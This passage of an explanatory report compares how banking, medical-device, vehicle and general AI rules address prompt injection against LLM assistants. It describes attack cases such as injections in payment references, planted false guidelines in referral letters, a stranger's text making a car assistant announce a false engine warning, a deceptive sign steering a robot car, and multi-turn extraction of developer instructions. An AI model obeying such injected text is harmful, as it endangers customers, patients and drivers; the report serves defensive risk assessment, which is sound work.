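Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model more broadly. The definition in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, includes models with qualitative inputs and outputs, which seems broad enough to cover an LLM that answers customers' questions. A bank must make a senior manager responsible for model risk, rank its models by importance and complexity, and have independent staff validate them. But the statement applies only to banks with permission to use their own models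 to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller banks.

Model validation also does not fully cover prompt injection. A validator normally checks whether a model gives good answers on ordinary data, so the bank's security staff have to test it against attacks as well.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals directly with cyber risk. It has applied since 17 January 2025 and binds bunq, a Dutch bank. The last column of the table gives examples of how a bank could apply DORA to an assistant.

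| Stage | Duty under DORA | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Identify and assess IT risks, with the board ultimately responsible | List every field in which a stranger can write |
| Buying a model | Keep a register of IT suppliers and put certain protections in their contracts | Require notice before the supplier changes the model |
| In use | Test systems that support critical functions at least once a year | Send injections to test accounts in payment references |
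| In use, for banks that supervisors select | Undergo simulated attacks on live systems, normally every three years | Let the testers try the assistant as a way in |
| After a major incident | Notify the supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Report what the assistant disclosed or did |

Whether an incident counts as major depends partly on how many customers it affects and how much money it costs. The weakness at bunq would probably not have qualified, because Blue41 found it in a controlled test. A bank may report a serious threat, but it doesn't have to.

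A separate EU law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), normally requires customers to approve an electronic payment with two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and possession of a phone. For online payments, the bank must also show the customer the amount and payee, and the approval code must work only for that amount and payee. If an injection changes the payee after the customer approves, the code becomes invalid. EU lawmakers wrote this rule, called strong customer authentication, long before banks had LLM assistants, but it is in effect a deterministic safeguard against a model manipulated by prompt injection.

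The rule has exceptions, including some payments of up to 30 euros and payments to people on the customer's list of trusted payees. It also doesn't help when the customer approves an account number from a forged invoice, because the code will be valid for the thief's account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a transfer, which should catch some of these forgeries. Neither rule prevents an assistant from displaying a false security request. The EU is preparing a successor to PSD2, but PSD2 still applied in December 2026.

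The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines specifically for AI on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The sections on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle and on the institution's capabilities take effect on 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The guidelines also make institutions responsible for managing the risks of AI from outside suppliers.

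The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) named prompt injection in its November 2025 consultation paper as a risk that can compromise a generative model's answers, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

In the meantime, MAS has published a white paper with a design for controlling agents, summarized in Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. In the design, software compares each action an agent proposes with stored controls, such as the bank's policies and the customer's mandate. It then denies the action, passes it to a person, carries it out or just observes it, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering. Like CaMeL and AuthGuard-R, this software controls an agent's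 actions but doesn't ensure that its answers are true.

The finance industry has its own, more explicit list of AI risks. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains an AI governance framework with a separate entry on prompt injection. Its examples include a third-party market report that distorts a summary for analysts, and a customer feedback form that biases loan or fraud decisions. These examples are useful to a bank that has thought only about payments. But the framework is voluntary, so no supervisor checks whether a bank has followed it.

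The entry also treats "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. A bank that used the term this way might test only whether its assistant breaks safety rules, and not whether it reveals a neighbour's balance to a customer who asks politely.

### Medical devices and health chatbots

In the US, the maker of a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve it before sale, although many low-risk devices are exempt. Since March 2023, section 524B of the main US law on food and drugs has added requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker's application must include:

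- a plan to find and fix weaknesses after release, with a way for outsiders to report them
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure
- a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

After release, the maker must supply security updates and act as soon as possible on any critical weakness that could cause uncontrolled risks. These duties would apply to a product that reads scans from outside clinics. Its maker should consider hidden text in the scans, even though the law does not name any particular attack.

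Some of these duties work better for ordinary software than for an LLM. A hospital can learn from the component list which open model a device contains, but not how readily the model follows hidden instructions. A security update may also block one injection while others still work. The maker would have more evidence to show the FDA if it limited what the model could do in the device.

The FDA has no separate approval route for generative AI and judges a product by its intended use and risks. In November 2024, its digital health advisers discussed how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits the second description, although the draft doesn't use the term.

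A maker can also get the FDA's agreement to certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must describe how the maker will test each change. For a replacement LLM, the tests should cover prompt injection as well as diagnostic accuracy.

US medical device rules apply to software if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. They exempt some software for health professionals, provided it does not analyse images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

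| System | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot that a user asks about nausea in pregnancy | Not a device, if the company does not offer it for medical purposes |
| An app sold to tell patients which drug to take | A device |
| An assistant that suggests a treatment to a doctor and shows the guideline behind it | Possibly exempt |
| A model that looks for polyps in live video | A device |

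The models that recommended thalidomide to a simulated patient belong in the first row. An app from the second row might give the same advice, but only the app's maker would need to show the FDA how it manages prompt injection attacks. People will still ask general chatbots about their health, and the risk to the patient depends on the answer, not on how the company described the product, although companies can reasonably object that nobody could test a general chatbot as a medical device on every subject it covers.

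The exemption for doctors' software has a different weakness. It depends on doctors being able to catch a bad recommendation by reviewing the basis for it. If an attacker plants a false guideline, the recommendation will match the evidence on the screen, and the doctor would need to look up the guideline somewhere else to catch the error.

Coverage under the EU's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a general chatbot can fall outside it too. Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must manage information security throughout development and set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Someone can post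 a letter containing an injection without logging in to the device, so access controls alone would not meet the broader duty to manage information security.

After releasing a medical device, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence on its safety. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, with shorter limits for a death or a serious threat to public health. This reporting depends on a doctor or patient suspecting the device.

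### Security inside a hospital

Hospitals themselves also connect general-purpose models to patient records, so they cannot leave all the security work to device makers. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (October 2026), Goh, Liu and colleagues set out what a hospital should check before and after it starts using an LLM. They draw on existing research to argue for a set of safeguards, but do not test them together.

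Under one proposal, a hospital's security team would verify before deployment where the training data came from, who has modified the model and whether it contains hidden triggers. A clinical committee would oversee tests of the model's medical reasoning. If a model passed the checks on its data but failed the later ones, the hospital would investigate further instead of just rejecting it, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. The hospital would then start with narrow tasks and review what data the model can reach and what it can do.

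Goh and colleagues propose four layers of protection for when the model is in use. The table shows how they apply to an injection in a referral letter.

| Layer | Likely effect on the injection |
|---|---|
| Verify the user's identity and limit the number of requests | Little, because an authorised doctor opens the letter |
| Screen the input for known attack patterns | Stops familiar wordings, but misses new ones |
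| Check that each tool call is within the permitted scope | Blocks a forbidden call, but not false content in a permitted one |
| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Works if that person notices the error |

Goh and colleagues call the fourth and last layer the most critical. Kearns's tests and Anthropic's approval experiment suggest that the third layer, which runs in ordinary code, is more dependable. A hospital still needs the fourth for decisions that code cannot judge, such as whether a change of medication makes sense. In their example, an assistant drafts discharge instructions and medication changes, and a clinician approves them before they enter the record.

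The article also recommends keeping each user's session memory separate, so that one person's conversation cannot leak into another's, and keeping passwords and patient data out of the developer's instructions. It cites an attack over several turns that raised the average success rate for extracting such instructions from 17.7 to 86.2 per cent across ten models. A hospital should therefore assume that an attacker will eventually read these instructions.

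### Vehicles

In the EU, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker cannot sell a new model until an authority has approved the model's cybersecurity. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The company first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cyber risk across development, production and use. For each vehicle type, it must then show the authority that it has assessed the risks, protected the vehicle against them and tested the protections. After release, it must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

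The US does not apply this regulation. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety agency's advice on cybersecurity is voluntary.

Regulation 155 lists many threats, such as false messages sent to a vehicle, badly secured apps and owners tricked into enabling an attack. The list predates LLM assistants in cars and leaves out prompt injection, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, including the risk from an assistant that reads strangers' messages.

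Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 for this work. The standard describes a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers trace how an attacker could cause harm, rate the harm and the difficulty of the attack, and decide what to do about the risk. Here is an illustrative entry for an assistant that reads messages aloud, using the false engine warning from Stappen and colleagues' taxonomy:

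| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The authenticity of the car's spoken warnings |
| Damage | The driver hears that the engine is about to fail, brakes hard on a motorway, and another car hits them |
| Threat | A stranger's message makes the assistant announce a false warning as though the car had issued it |
| Attack path | The stranger texts the driver; the phone passes the text to the car; the driver asks for new messages; the model follows the injection and speaks the warning |
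| Safety impact | Severe, because someone could die |
| Attack feasibility | High |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk |

The standard also rates financial, operational and privacy impacts, but safety matters most here. Companies can choose their own scales for feasibility. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for the effort an attack needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. An example formula then gives the risk on a scale from 1 to 5:

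R = 1 + I × F

I stands for impact, which is 0 if negligible, 1 if moderate, 1.5 if major and 2 if severe. F stands for feasibility, which is 0 if very low, 1 if low, 1.5 if medium and 2 if high. The next table gives illustrative scores for a simple injection, one that is hard to find, and the same hard-to-find injection after somebody has posted its text online.

| Factor | Simple injection | Hard-to-find injection | The hard one, once public |
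|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary: 0 | Ordinary: 0 | Ordinary: 0 |
| Total | 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |
| Risk, with severe impact | 5 | 1 | 5 |

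So the same text can go from the lowest risk to the highest overnight, with no change to the car. This can also happen with ordinary software attacks, but copying an injection takes no more skill than forwarding a message. A manufacturer should rate the effort needed to copy an injection as well as the effort needed to write it. Like Nassi and colleagues' ratings, the points leave out how often the assistant follows the injected instructions, so engineers still need to test that.

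To reduce the risk, the manufacturer could keep text messages away from the model. Ordinary code would announce the sender and have a speech program read the text word for word. Real warnings would come only from the car's diagnostic system, with their own sound. A stranger could still write that the engine is about to fail, but the driver would hear it as a text from an unknown number. If this lowered the impact from severe to moderate, the risk would fall from 5 to 3, even though sending the text would be as easy as before. But the assistant could no longer summarise messages or suggest replies.

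### Is a deceptive sign a safety problem or a security problem?

Carmakers use separate standards for different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when there is no fault but the design cannot handle a situation, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

When a sign made GPT-4o order the small robot car forward, no component had failed, so ISO 26262 would not cover the hazard. If the words had been there by chance, perhaps in an advertisement on a bus, the hazard would fall under ISO 21448. Because an attacker designed the sign, the hazard is a security problem, even though the attack touched none of the car's electronics. In both cases the weakness is that the model follows written words despite having recognised an obstacle.

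If the work is divided by cause, neither safety engineers nor security engineers may address this weakness. Safety engineers may estimate that misleading words rarely appear by chance in a dangerous place, and accept the risk. Security engineers may concentrate on the car's radio links and internal network, and never consider words written on a piece of cardboard. The two teams need to test the same scenes, with the security team choosing the most harmful wording and placement. They can also share a remedy, such as an emergency brake that works independently of the model.

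### Standards and laws for AI in general

ETSI, the European standards organisation, published TS 104 223 in 2025. It sets basic security requirements for AI in any sector, from design to disposal, and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Developers should assess threats, document their prompts, test before release and monitor the system in use. ETSI has since developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary, but a hospital or bank could require compliance in its contract with a supplier.

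Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change the systems' use, output or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits this description, although the article does not name it.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

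| System | Does Article 15 apply? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that shows balances and makes payments | Not normally | – |
| AI that assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical device that a notified body must assess | Yes, with possible limits | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-related AI in a car | Only through future vehicle rules | No fixed date in the Act |
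| Safety-related AI in a factory robot | Only through machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |

The Act in the first row does not list answering questions about an account as a high-risk use, so its cybersecurity article would not have covered the attack on bunq's assistant even without the delay. The bank's duties therefore come mainly from DORA and payment law.

The Act places vehicles in Section B of its list of product laws. Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to products in that section, and Article 15 is not among them. According to the amendment, the laws in Section B will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", so a carmaker's binding duties on cybersecurity still come from Regulation 155. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, correctly links the August 2028 start date for high-risk duties to Section A. *Digital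 Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, incorrectly gives that date for vehicle safety components.

Medical devices remain in Section A, so their makers will have to meet both the device rules and the AI Act. The European Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* calls the outcome for devices a "partial compromise", since machinery got a fuller exception.

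That exception matters for robots because the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. But the amendment also requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Makers of factory robots should therefore face similar duties at about the same time, under a different law. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires safety-related control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by others to create a hazard.

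The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only provides convenience or helps the user does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a help function that explains a medical pump's menus would probably not qualify, while one that could change the dose would. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, White & Case expects this to help businesses that use AI for everyday operations. Before relying on the exception, a manufacturer should check what an injected instruction could make the function do.

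Older products may be exempt from the new duties for years. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the LLM inside a device counts as a significant change. There is a good case that it does, because the new model may resist different attacks from the old one. But if every improvement triggered a full assessment, some manufacturers might keep a weaker model to avoid the work.

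### How the sectors compare

| | Banks | Medical devices | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before release | Usually only the bank | The FDA or a notified body, except for many low-risk products | An approval authority, but not in the US |
| What follows release | Supervision, incident reports and, in the EU, regular testing | Security updates and incident reports | Monitoring and yearly reports under Regulation 155 |
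| Where prompt injection appears by name | FINOS's framework and MAS's consultation paper | Research and advice for hospitals | Research on in-car assistants |
| Main strength | EU law ties approval to an exact payment | Makers must plan for weaknesses found after sale | Engineers trace an attack from a stranger's text to an injury |
| Main gap | Little control over false answers | General chatbots can fall outside device law | Deceptive signs can fall between safety and security |

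The vehicle rules give designers the most useful method, threat analysis. A hospital could use it to trace a referral letter from the post room to a prescription, and a bank could use it to trace a payment reference to the customer's screen. The banking rules have the strongest requirement for a single action. A hospital could copy it by making a doctor's approval valid only for one patient, drug and dose, so that an injection could not change the order afterwards.

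Outside approval gives patients and drivers protection that bank customers lack, because a company that wants to sell a product may be too easily satisfied with its own tests. However, reviewers assess a product at one moment, and an attacker may find a working injection the following week. Banks can then respond faster than device makers. Positive Security's bank repaired its website within hours, whereas a device maker may need a new review before making a major change. Agreeing on changes in advance, as the FDA allows, could reduce this delay if the agreements included tests against new attacks.

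None of these laws specifies how much resistance to prompt injection is enough. A company has to assess the risk and justify its safeguards, but two companies could accept very different attack success rates and both believe they comply. A single permitted rate would not solve this, because results from different tests are seldom comparable. Regulators could instead set limits on outcomes, such as the largest payment an assistant may make without separate approval, or the changes to a prescription it may never make. An inspector could check these limits in ordinary code, without judging how well the model resists prompt injection.
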